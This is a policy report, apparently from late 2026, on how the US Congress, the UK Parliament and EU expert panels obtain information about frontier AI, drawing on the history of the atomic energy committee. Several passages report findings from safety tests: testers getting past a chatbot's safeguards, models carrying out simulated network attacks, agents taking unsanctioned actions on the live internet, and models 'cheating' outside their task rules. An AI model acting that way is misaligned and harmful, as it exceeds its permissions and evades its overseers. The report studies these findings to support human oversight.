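The committee came to read "currently" as covering plans under discussion as well as decisions already made. Members who heard about a plan early could try to change it. In late 1949, the AEC's scientific advisers and most of its commissioners opposed an urgent effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Brien McMahon, the committee's chairman, urged Truman to build it, and Truman approved the work in January 1950. McMahon was one of several influences on Truman, since military leaders also wanted the bomb.

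Congress also gave the committee more formal control. The 1954 Act required nuclear cooperation agreements with other countries to be laid before the committee for 30 days. By 1963 the AEC's entire budget needed authorising legislation, which the committee wrote. The AEC's need for money probably did more to keep information coming than the wording of its duty to inform the committee.

Members also learned things that officials had missed or withheld. In late 1960 some of them toured NATO bases in Europe and saw allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent their unauthorised use. They reported this to President Kennedy early in 1961, and in 1962 he ordered electronic locks for nuclear weapons in Europe.

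In 1956 the AEC's safety advisers found too little evidence that a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The AEC kept their report from the public and approved construction anyway, but one of its commissioners told Congress about the doubts. The following year the Joint Committee wrote the Price-Anderson Act, which made the AEC publish its advisers' reports on reactor licences. The act also limited the nuclear industry's liability for an accident and promised up to $500 million of government money for damage that private insurance did not cover.

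### An overseer that became an advocate

The best-known criticism of the committee is *Government of the Atom* (1963), by Harold Green, a lawyer who had worked for the AEC, and the political scientist Alan Rosenthal. They thought it was probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. They argued that it combined powers the Constitution separates, because its members helped make decisions they were later supposed to review. The committee often wanted the executive to build more, and faster. For example, several members championed a nuclear-powered bomber. Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961, after 15 years and about $1 billion, before any aircraft had flown on nuclear power.

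An overseer is captured when it starts to serve the field it oversees. The atomic committee was captured, but it did not simply obey companies. In 1956 its leading Democrats fought the private utilities by trying to have the government build its own power reactors. They shared the industry's goal of a large nuclear programme but disagreed with the utilities about who should own it.

Some of the reasons were ordinary. Committee members Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, Henry Jackson of Washington and Albert Gore Sr. of Tennessee all represented states with major nuclear sites. James Ramey, who ran the committee's staff, became an AEC commissioner in 1962. Secrecy also kept out many of the scientists and local groups who might have objected. Because the committee handled nearly all nuclear bills, other committees had little reason to develop the expertise to challenge it.

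The committee's members could reasonably defend promoting reactors, because the 1954 Act had made it national policy to encourage the atomic industry. Their long service also let them question officials in detail. In 1957 they held public hearings on radioactive fallout from weapons tests, a subject on which the AEC had been reassuring, and in 1961 their staff criticised how the AEC licensed reactors. Congress created separate licensing boards the next year. But these efforts were mostly about how to run a nuclear programme well, and a legislator who doubted that the country should have so many reactors would have got little help from the committee.

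By the 1970s that doubt was common. In 1974 Congress passed a law breaking up the AEC, largely because the agency was both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Chet Holifield and John Pastore, two of the committee's strongest defenders, retired from Congress over the next two years, and other committees wanted a share of energy policy. The House took away the committee's power over bills in January 1977, and Congress abolished it by law that September. Its work was divided among several committees, and the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still have a duty to inform the committees that oversee them.

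### Members who know but may not speak

Since 1980 the law has also required US intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". In extraordinary circumstances, however, the president may limit notice of a covert action to eight members of Congress, often called the Gang of Eight: the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Since 2010 the president has had to give the other committee members a general description of what the eight were told.

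A secret briefing can leave a legislator almost powerless. In July 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, on a secret NSA surveillance programme. Rockefeller wrote to Cheney that he could not fully evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer, and he kept a sealed copy of the letter. The New York Times revealed the programme more than two years later, and the administration could then say that it had told Congress.

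A member with such knowledge can press officials in private, ask for a closed hearing, or try to restrict a programme's money in the secret part of a spending bill. The Senate's rules also allow the Intelligence Committee to vote to publish classified information. The president then has five days to object, and the full Senate may have to decide. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read part of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But a chamber can still punish a member who reveals secrets, and that member may lose access to any more.

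In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned publicly that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records under that law in 2015, after Edward Snowden had leaked documents about it. The leak probably did more than Wyden's warning to bring about the reform.

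Members told about the government's classified tests of AI models would have the same difficulty, and would also need to understand technical evidence. A briefing for eight leaders without expert staff would therefore be of limited use. A better arrangement would give access to every member of the responsible committee and a few cleared specialists, and set a date for an unclassified summary.

Even a strong legal duty on the executive does not protect committee members from decisions made inside Congress. On 1 and 2 December 2026, House investigators were due to interview two senior executives of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, in private. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that its Republican chairman had excluded the committee. Himes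 argued that the committee's regular intelligence briefings had prepared it to ask how advanced chips had ended up in China. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* (Solender and Curi, 2026) cites Democratic sources who said their party had no part in the decision.

### Subpoenas from January

The November 2026 elections will change who makes such decisions. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will take control of both chambers when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

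Until then, they can mostly only ask. In August, House Democrats wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to testify under oath about recent security incidents. The Next Web pointed out that minority members cannot call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, so the decision belonged to the Republican Speaker and committee chairs. Democrats on the House committee on competition with China have instead held "shadow hearings", which can publicise what experts already know but have no legal force, so they cannot make a developer hand over test results. At one in early December, they questioned three outside experts about automated cyberattacks and Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*.

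Some of the incoming chairs should be able to issue subpoenas on their own. Under current rules, the chair of the House Oversight Committee only has to consult the senior minority member first, as National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) explains. The chair of the Senate homeland security committee can also subpoena documents and witnesses unilaterally, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025). If those rules stay in place, Senator Maggie Hassan will have that power for her planned hearings on AI.

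A committee chair cannot force the administration to comply with a subpoena, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026), which also reports that the White House counsel has already warned the likely Oversight chair that his investigations could amount to "blatant criminality". Developers may be easier to question because they cannot claim executive privilege (the president's right to keep some internal advice secret) and have an interest in good relations with the people who will write AI laws.

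Congress can therefore start demanding information about AI without a new committee. But no one has a continuing duty to provide that information without being asked, and no one group of members follows the subject closely enough to notice when something is missing.

### A committee or a commission?

The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a joint select committee, with members from both chambers, to address the danger of automated AI research, in which AI systems develop other AI systems. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has proposed a select committee to bring together the Senate's scattered AI work. He wrote to both candidates for Senate Democratic leader while withholding his endorsement, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. One of them, Chris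 Van Hollen, supported the idea and said he thought Congress needed a joint committee.

Zoë Baird, who advised the last Commerce Secretary under President Biden and is now a fellow at the Center for American Progress, would rather have outsiders in the room. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) she proposes a bipartisan commission of congressional committee leaders, former officials, public interest groups, independent experts and companies, including AI developers. It would make its first report within six months, on four subjects:

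- what the federal government should do about AI, and what abilities it needs to build
- what developers and users of AI should be responsible for, and how to enforce this
- how developers, agencies and allied countries should share information
- which international agreements are most urgent.

The third subject comes closest to the problem of visibility, but Baird describes its aim as letting regulators see risks early and does not mention a continuing flow of information to Congress. A commission could recommend one, and might if its members from Congress insisted.

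| Proposed body | Independence | Power to compel | Information role only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint select committee | Separate from the executive and developers, but party leaders would choose its members | Whatever subpoena power the two chambers grant | Only if other committees keep the power to write bills |
| Select committee of one chamber | The same | Whatever that chamber grants | The same |
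| Baird's commission | Separate from the executive, but developers would have seats | Baird proposes none; a law could grant subpoenas | Yes, though it would recommend laws |

Baird cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. Congress gave it subpoena power, which it used against the Federal Aviation Administration and the Pentagon when they were slow to produce records. An AI commission without that power would depend on what companies and agencies chose to share, and the companies with seats could learn early which facts about themselves or their competitors were likely to appear in the report. Developers could serve as witnesses rather than members and still supply much of the technical knowledge that a commission needs.

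Baird would give the commission six months to produce its first report, which is fast by OTA's standards. In October she hoped that Congress would be ready to act by spring, but even if the new Congress created the commission in its first week, the report would not come until July.

### Can Congress create the duty without the president?

Creating a new committee would be easier than creating a duty to inform it. The House can set up a select committee by a simple majority in the rules it adopts in January. A Senate committee needs only a Senate resolution, and a joint committee needs only a resolution passed by both chambers, so President Trump could not veto either. However, opponents could filibuster a resolution in the Senate, and ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, four more than the Democrats will have.

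Requiring the Commerce Department or the NSA to inform Congress would take a law, as it did in 1946 for atomic energy. Trump has resisted most AI regulation and could veto it. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. On the current count, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees signs that such majorities might exist for whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting to Congress. He also suggests using bills that Congress has to pass anyway. A duty to inform could go into a defence or spending bill, which a president is less willing to veto over one clause.

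Without a duty to report to it, a new committee would have to rely on subpoenas. Appropriations committees could create a similar duty by demanding regular reports as a condition of funding, but they would have to cooperate with a committee that some of their colleagues do not want.

### The fight over jurisdiction

Committee chairs could lose jurisdiction to a new committee. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", WFTV reported. Wyden, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see what topics the new committee would cover, and Bernie Sanders, another likely chair, did not immediately endorse the idea. In the House, the likely Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, declined in October to rule out a select panel. By November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect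 their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer over Van Hollen on 1 December. Schumer had not said whether he wanted a new committee, though his spokeswoman said he was planning an AI agenda with the incoming chairs, who have the most reason to oppose a new committee. Three days later, lawmakers had still not decided whether to create one in the Senate, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

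The chairs' objections are self-interested, but some evidence supports them. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that earlier AI working groups and committees produced only basic proposals and road maps. Schumer's own bipartisan group recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion on AI over three years, but Hickenlooper says that people still think Congress has done nothing. A new committee with the same members and no new access could easily have the same result.

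House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with chairs from both parties. If an AI incident occurs, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened and advise Congress. This approach might be quick, and it does not threaten anyone's jurisdiction. But a caucus cannot issue subpoenas, and contacts who share information voluntarily can leave out embarrassing details.

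### Who would sit on it?

Industry influence is already in dispute, although no joint committee on AI exists yet. In December 2025 House Democrats launched a Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy to develop expertise "in partnership with the innovation community" and others (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025). It is a party group with no power to compel anyone. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* reports that the commission's five leaders received outsized support from AI-linked donors and political groups. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president among others, endorsed one of them, Josh Gottheimer. Lofgren, who is also one of the five, represents part of Silicon Valley. She will probably chair the House Science Committee, where AI is one of her priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make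 Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*.

Donations do not prove capture, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Gottheimer's bill to give the NSA mandatory access to frontier models also hardly seems a favour to the industry. The atomic committee's history suggests watching for a less obvious problem, in which members come to see a technology's success as their own.

Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that after the election more than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to keep allies of the technology industry from chairing key committees. They wanted chairs who would commit to binding rules and refuse money from the industry's political funds. Refusing the money seems sensible, but a committee made up only of members who had already decided what the rules should be might read the evidence as selectively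 as the atomic enthusiasts did. It would be better to appoint members who disagree with one another, limit how long they serve, and restrict how soon their staff can take jobs with developers.

Congress could also reduce the risk of capture by giving the new committee access to information but no control over legislation. It would receive the test results, question officials and developers, and pass its findings to the Commerce, armed services and intelligence committees. Cruz and the other chairs would keep their jurisdiction and their committees would still write the bills, so no single committee could shape AI policy alone. But the chairs could ignore the new committee. The atomic committee got answers partly because officials needed its approval for their budget. An AI committee without that power would depend more on subpoenas, a statutory duty to inform it, and colleagues willing to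 use its findings.

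## The UK AI Security Institute and Parliament

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government and publishes many of its findings, which MPs can read at the same time as the public. Rishi Sunak's government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the next government renamed it in February 2025. It is part of the executive and has no statutory powers. Developers choose whether to give it access to their models, and no law prevents ministers from halting its reports, as American officials reportedly halted CAISI's in June 2026.

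### A new home in the Cabinet Office

The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the department. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Parliament did not need to approve the move, because no Act requires the institute to exist or specifies where it belongs. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations.

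The Cabinet Office also took charge of AI strategy and getting the civil service to use more AI. One department therefore both promotes AI within government and tests whether frontier models are safe. This conflict of interest is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's because the institute doesn't regulate anyone. But a minister who had just bought a developer's product for thousands of officials might not welcome a report on the product's failings.

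The institute is well funded for a body of its kind. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, puts its annual budget at about £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100, some of whom left better-paid jobs at AI companies. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

### Access by consent

The institute had tested more than 30 models by January 2026, when a minister told Parliament that close collaboration with developers was "the best way to proceed", as Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report, describes how the institute's experts got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they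 have tested. Developers benefit from the collaboration because the experts tell them about the problems, which they then try to fix.

The US government can also end this access. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called Britain's access to models before release "really, really unique", since only the United States had the same access, according to ITPro's *Reports*. On 12 October he announced that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had previously blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States. The institute's new evaluations followed work with both the developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Britain could pass a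 law requiring companies to hand over models, but that law could not remove a US restriction on exporting them.

The government's published memorandums with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are general and not legally binding, and the detailed terms of testing are not public. In 2024 the institute said it would publish selected results but withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It also said it would keep its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. The institute's staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint. The New York Times agreed not to name a system that had given the institute's testers instructions for making a biological weapon.

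These limits are mostly sensible, but an MP who finds no report on a new model has little way of knowing why. The institute may have found nothing alarming, found something too dangerous to publish, given in to the developer, or never received the model. If it published a list of every model it tested, with the dates of access and a broad reason for withholding any results, MPs could tell which explanation applied and attackers would learn very little.

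### Two publications from 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days later. In one test, the model completed an entire attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed the attack. In May the institute reported that a newer version of the model had completed it in 6 of 10.

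Ten attempts are too few to show that the second version's success rate was double the first's. If the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The simulated network also had no staff defending it, so the test cannot show how the model would do against a well-protected company. A legislator could safely conclude in April that a model could now sometimes carry out a long attack from start to finish without help, at least on a weakly defended network.

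When the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, a member of Congress could have read two-month-old British test results on a related model. The British report could not explain the department's decision, but it was a firmer basis than press coverage for questioning officials.

In August the institute reported on 122 test runs in which AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. This is about one action for every six runs, although several may have come from the same run. The setting matters more than the number because an agent on the internet, unlike one in a simulation, can affect people who never agreed to take part. An MP could use the report to ask developers how they confine agents during tests, and whom they notify and how quickly when an agent escapes.

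The institute has also studied what it calls cheating, when a model acts outside its task or breaks the task's stated rules. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the institute's finding that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve.

In October Narayan said that amendments to a cybersecurity bill would deal with "loss-of-control" risks, including how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. The institute's work may have contributed to this, but so may the well-publicised incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, criticised the announcement for containing no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

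### What Parliament can find out for itself

Several parliamentary bodies could check or add to what the institute publishes, and each can obtain a different part of the evidence.

| Body | What it can obtain about frontier models | What it cannot obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Select committees | Public or private evidence from ministers, officials, companies and former staff | Prompt enforcement of a summons, or much from a witness who stays abroad |
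| Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) | Published research and interviews with willing experts | Anything the holder prefers to keep |
| National Audit Office (NAO) | Government records needed for an audit, including those of the institute | A developer's own records on training and release |
| Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) | Secret material from the intelligence agencies, unless a minister refuses | Details of most current operations, or a right to publish secrets |

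The House of Commons gives its select committees the power to send for "persons, papers and records". A committee cannot use this power to summon an MP or a peer, so ministers attend by convention. Officials attend under Cabinet Office guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, under which they speak for their ministers. An institute scientist could therefore describe a test result to a committee, but would be expected to defend the government's policy on the matter or say nothing about it.

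A private witness can refuse to appear with little fear of punishment. Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the European Union, ignored a summons from the Commons culture committee in 2018. The House found him in contempt and admonished him in April 2019, and less than four months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser. The House has not imprisoned anyone since 1880 or fined anyone since 1666. In 2022 its Privileges Committee recommended making it a crime to ignore a summons without a reasonable excuse, but Parliament has not done so.

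Committees can obtain evidence more easily when the person who holds it is in Britain. In November 2018 the culture committee wanted internal Facebook documents held by an American businessman who was visiting London. Parliament's serjeant-at-arms went to his hotel, and the committee obtained the papers within days and published them in December. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, stayed in the United States and declined the committee's invitations. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a committee could summon its managers more easily than those of OpenAI or Anthropic, whose senior executives mostly work in California.

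The whole House has to pass a motion called a humble address to order papers from most government departments. The motion can work quickly if a majority insists. In December 2018 MPs voted to hold ministers in contempt for withholding legal advice on leaving the European Union, and the government published the advice the next day. However, a government with a comfortable majority would rarely lose such a vote.

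Most of what committees learn about AI comes from people who agree to talk to them. On 8 July 2026 three ministers, including Narayan, answered questions for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), and the House published the transcript the same day. The committee, whose title gained "innovation and science" after Burnham's reorganisation, then produced a report called *Guardrails for Growth*, which the Society for Computers & Law summarises in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Former employees described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns, which technical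 tests would not have revealed.

The reorganisation has complicated the committee's work. The committee examines the business department, but the Cabinet Office now runs the institute, and a different Commons committee normally examines the Cabinet Office. Narayan holds posts in both departments, so either committee could question him, but each might expect the other to follow the institute closely.

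POST is the nearest British equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment, but it is much smaller. It writes short, externally reviewed briefings for both Houses and has no power to demand evidence. In January 2025 it published two briefings on AI in mental healthcare. Such briefings help MPs understand how people use a technology, but POST could not have found out how Mythos performed until the institute or Anthropic published information about it.

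The NAO, which audits government spending for the Commons, has the strongest right of access. Under the National Audit Act 1983, its head can see any departmental document he reasonably needs when examining whether a department has used its money well. A parliamentary commission, not a minister, proposes the NAO's budget. If the NAO audited the institute, it could compare the tests staff ran with those they published and ask why any were left out. It would have to protect confidential results, and the Act bars it from questioning the merits of government policy. Its AI work so far has dealt with how departments use the technology. A 2024 NAO study led to a Public Accounts Committee report in March 2025, which warned that old computer systems and poor data were holding back AI in government.

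The ISC has nine members from both Houses, whom Parliament chooses from the prime minister's nominees. It oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that includes the National Cyber Security Centre, so it could learn how the agencies use the institute's findings. It is less clear whether the committee could examine the institute itself. Its remit covers some intelligence work in the Cabinet Office, but moving the institute there does not automatically extend that remit. The prime minister sees the committee's reports before publication and can remove material that would harm the agencies' work. Boris Johnson received its report on Russia in October 2019, but Parliament did not get it until the following July. The committee's recent major inquiries have concerned states such as China and Iran, not frontier AI.

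### A warning that ministers chose to publish

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 about the growing risks. The next day, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up mainly of the chairs of Commons select committees. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he told the committee the institute believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* adds that the institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress.

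The government posted the AI Security Institute (2026) letter at 3.24 pm on the day of the hearing, so the chairs had little or no time to study it before questioning the prime minister. Even so, the public could read the warning one day after he received it, a far shorter delay than in most of the American cases.

But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* states that Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter. The letter also supported his policy, since he used the hearing to call for an international agreement on human control of AI at the G20 summit that Britain will host in 2027. The institute's independence would face a harder test if its directors wrote that a model the government was about to adopt was unsafe, or that ministers' plans would not work.

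The institute's ordinary reports are better evidence of its independence. It publishes unflattering results about companies that the government wants as investors and suppliers, and Mint's article argues that it has no commercial conflicts of interest. But the institute depends on those companies' goodwill for early access to new models, which gives it a reason to be tactful about the models it has already tested.

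Ministers have also made clear that the institute serves the government first. On 16 July a minister told the Lords that it was "ensuring that the Government have the best understanding of model capabilities", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Parliament benefits from that understanding only as far as ministers and developers allow the institute to share it.

### A statutory footing

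In January 2025 the government told MPs that it would put the institute on a statutory footing and would soon consult on binding rules for the most powerful models. The Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) describes the aim as strengthening the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers. Almost two years later, Parliament had not passed such a law.

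In a report of 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, called for a law that would establish the institute and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to it for review, evaluation and testing. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee also called for a separate oversight body that could prohibit a system or order its withdrawal. *Guardrails for Growth* proposes a similar division of roles. The institute would supply technical evidence, ministers answerable to Parliament would decide what risks are acceptable, and a new regulator would enforce the limits, if necessary by pausing high-risk training.

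Under either plan, the institute's mandate would remain close to information-only. The human rights committee's plan would divide the work less clearly, because its oversight body would also carry out tests, and the two bodies might compete for the same few experts.

The government was due to reply to the human rights committee by 14 November. The deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Ministers have not ruled out a law. Narayan said in August that he would look at compulsory testing if regulation seemed likely to help, and in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government had declined to back a private member's bill to ban superintelligent AI but was exploring narrower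 measures.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the institute flexible. Developers may speak more freely to testers who cannot punish them, and may hand over a model earlier if the law sets no deadline they can wait for. The institute can also change its tests as models change, while a legal definition of a powerful model may soon be out of date. Britain has limited leverage over American companies, which could delay a British release to avoid an unwelcome duty. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, add that an AI Act would take time to draft and put into effect, and that developers keep updating their systems after release.

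Much of this argument concerns compulsory access, which is only one of the changes that a statutory footing could bring. Parliament could make each of these separately:

- Establish the institute by law, so that ministers could not close it or change its purpose without Parliament's consent.
- Give it a right to test models, so that a developer could not withhold an embarrassing one.
- Require it to report to Parliament, with a fixed timetable and a rule that ministers may not edit its findings.

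The Office for Budget Responsibility shows how the first and third could work. It produces the government's official economic forecasts and gets its money from the Treasury, but a 2011 Act requires it to be objective and impartial and to lay its reports before Parliament. Ministers cannot appoint its chair without the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee. A similar law for the institute would stop a future government from quietly ending the public reports, and it would require almost nothing new of developers. It would not give the institute access to more models, and it would not have helped when the United States blocked access. Results too dangerous to publish could go to the ISC, if Parliament extended that committee's remit.

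A right to test models would help the institute more but also lose it more goodwill. It seems worth having as a reserve power that ministers would use only when a company refused a reasonable request. Developers that already cooperate would notice little change, and any that stopped would have to explain why.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the Lords in October, offers one opportunity to give the institute statutory powers. Lord Tarassenko has proposed three amendments on this, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Ministers have proposed 64 amendments to the bill, some of which would give the Cabinet Office new powers over technology contracts.

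## Expert panels in the European Union and internationally

An expert panel is a group of specialists who advise public bodies part-time, mostly while keeping their ordinary jobs. Three such panels now report on frontier AI. The EU's scientific panel can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to obtain documents from a developer. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel have no similar way to obtain documents and rely mainly on published evidence.

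| Panel | Who chooses the experts | Unpublished information | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | By request to the Commission's AI Office, which may refuse | The AI Office and national authorities |
| International AI Safety Report | Its chair, with advisers whom governments nominate | Only what the holders choose to share | Governments and the public |
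| UN panel | The UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Only what the holders choose to share | UN member states and the public |

### Sixty experts for the AI Office

Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, provides for a scientific panel to advise national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets the detailed rules. The Commission selects up to 60 experts after an open call, without the European Parliament's involvement, and appoints them for renewable two-year terms.

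During their term, experts may not work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They could still leave a developer shortly before joining the panel or go to one straight afterwards. Deciding which contracts could affect independence also takes judgement. Two members, Adam Gleave and Marius Hobbhahn, founded organisations that test frontier models, and such testers often need a developer's cooperation to see a model early. The panel's secretariat publishes the experts' CVs and declarations of interest.

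Excluding such people would have deprived the panel of much of its expertise. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, argued that the panel needed people with direct experience of finding the risks in models from outside the leading companies. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, complained that national governments had pressed the Commission into setting quotas. At least four-fifths of the experts must come from EU countries or from Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and each of these countries should have at least one expert if it has a suitable candidate. Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply a specialist in advanced AI, and wanted the Commission to use its right to make exceptions.

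The European Commission followed the quotas closely, according to its published list of members. All 27 EU countries have an expert. Citizens of the EU, Iceland and Norway hold 49 of the 60 seats, one more than the minimum. The other 11 went to people from countries such as the United States, Britain, Canada and China.

### The qualified alert

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the law presumes that a model meets these conditions if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would need about 116 days to do that many. The Commission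 can also designate a model that took less computing power but is equally capable.

An alert goes through these steps:

1. Some members draft it, on their own initiative if they wish. It must give the facts, the reasons and a contact at the company.
2. A majority of the panel's members, 31 if all 60 seats are full, must approve it.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act or to close the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when it has received that information.
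4. Before acting, the AI Office informs the AI Board, on which each national government has a representative.
5. The Commission may then demand documents from the company under Article 91, evaluate the model under Article 92, or use Article 93 to order safety measures or take the model off the market.

When the Commission evaluates a model, Article 92 lets it request access to the model itself, including its source code, rather than rely only on documents. It can also appoint members of the panel to do the testing. The panel's own mandate is almost entirely to provide information, because the Commission makes every binding decision.

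The panel can also ask for a company's documents without issuing an alert. At least a third of the members must agree, and the panel must show that it could not do its task without the documents. The AI Office may refuse, for example to protect trade secrets. If it agrees, only the rapporteur, who leads the task, and the contributors (normally two) may read what the company sends. The other 57 members might then have to vote on an alert based on documents they had not seen.

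The rules also favour questions that the AI Office has already asked. The office pays experts only for tasks it requested, and only a rapporteur appointed by the panel's secretariat can ask for documents. The AI Office and the Commission's research service run that secretariat. Members worried about a model that the AI Office was ignoring would have to work unpaid and might have no rapporteur to request documents. They could still question willing witnesses, since any three members can ask for a public-interest hearing with outside groups or companies. The secretariat must publish who took part and what they concluded.

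No qualified alert was publicly known by early November 2026. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions none, though it does mention a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, how far people can monitor them, and AI systems that improve themselves. The panel could still have sent the AI Office an alert in secret. The secretariat has to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they contain business secrets or affect the EU's strategic interests, but the regulation doesn't specify whether an alert counts as an opinion or a recommendation.

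In the summer of 2025, MLex reported that the Commission was counting on alerts from the expert panel to investigate possible violations during the year before its enforcement powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, ten months into that year.

### The first binding requests

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. Article 101 of the Act caps the fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

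On 29 August it sent its first binding requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides into two sets:

- One set asked about the safety and security of models, including independent outside evaluations and how companies monitor a model after release.
- The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. It asked for the summaries and for an account of how the companies comply with copyright law.

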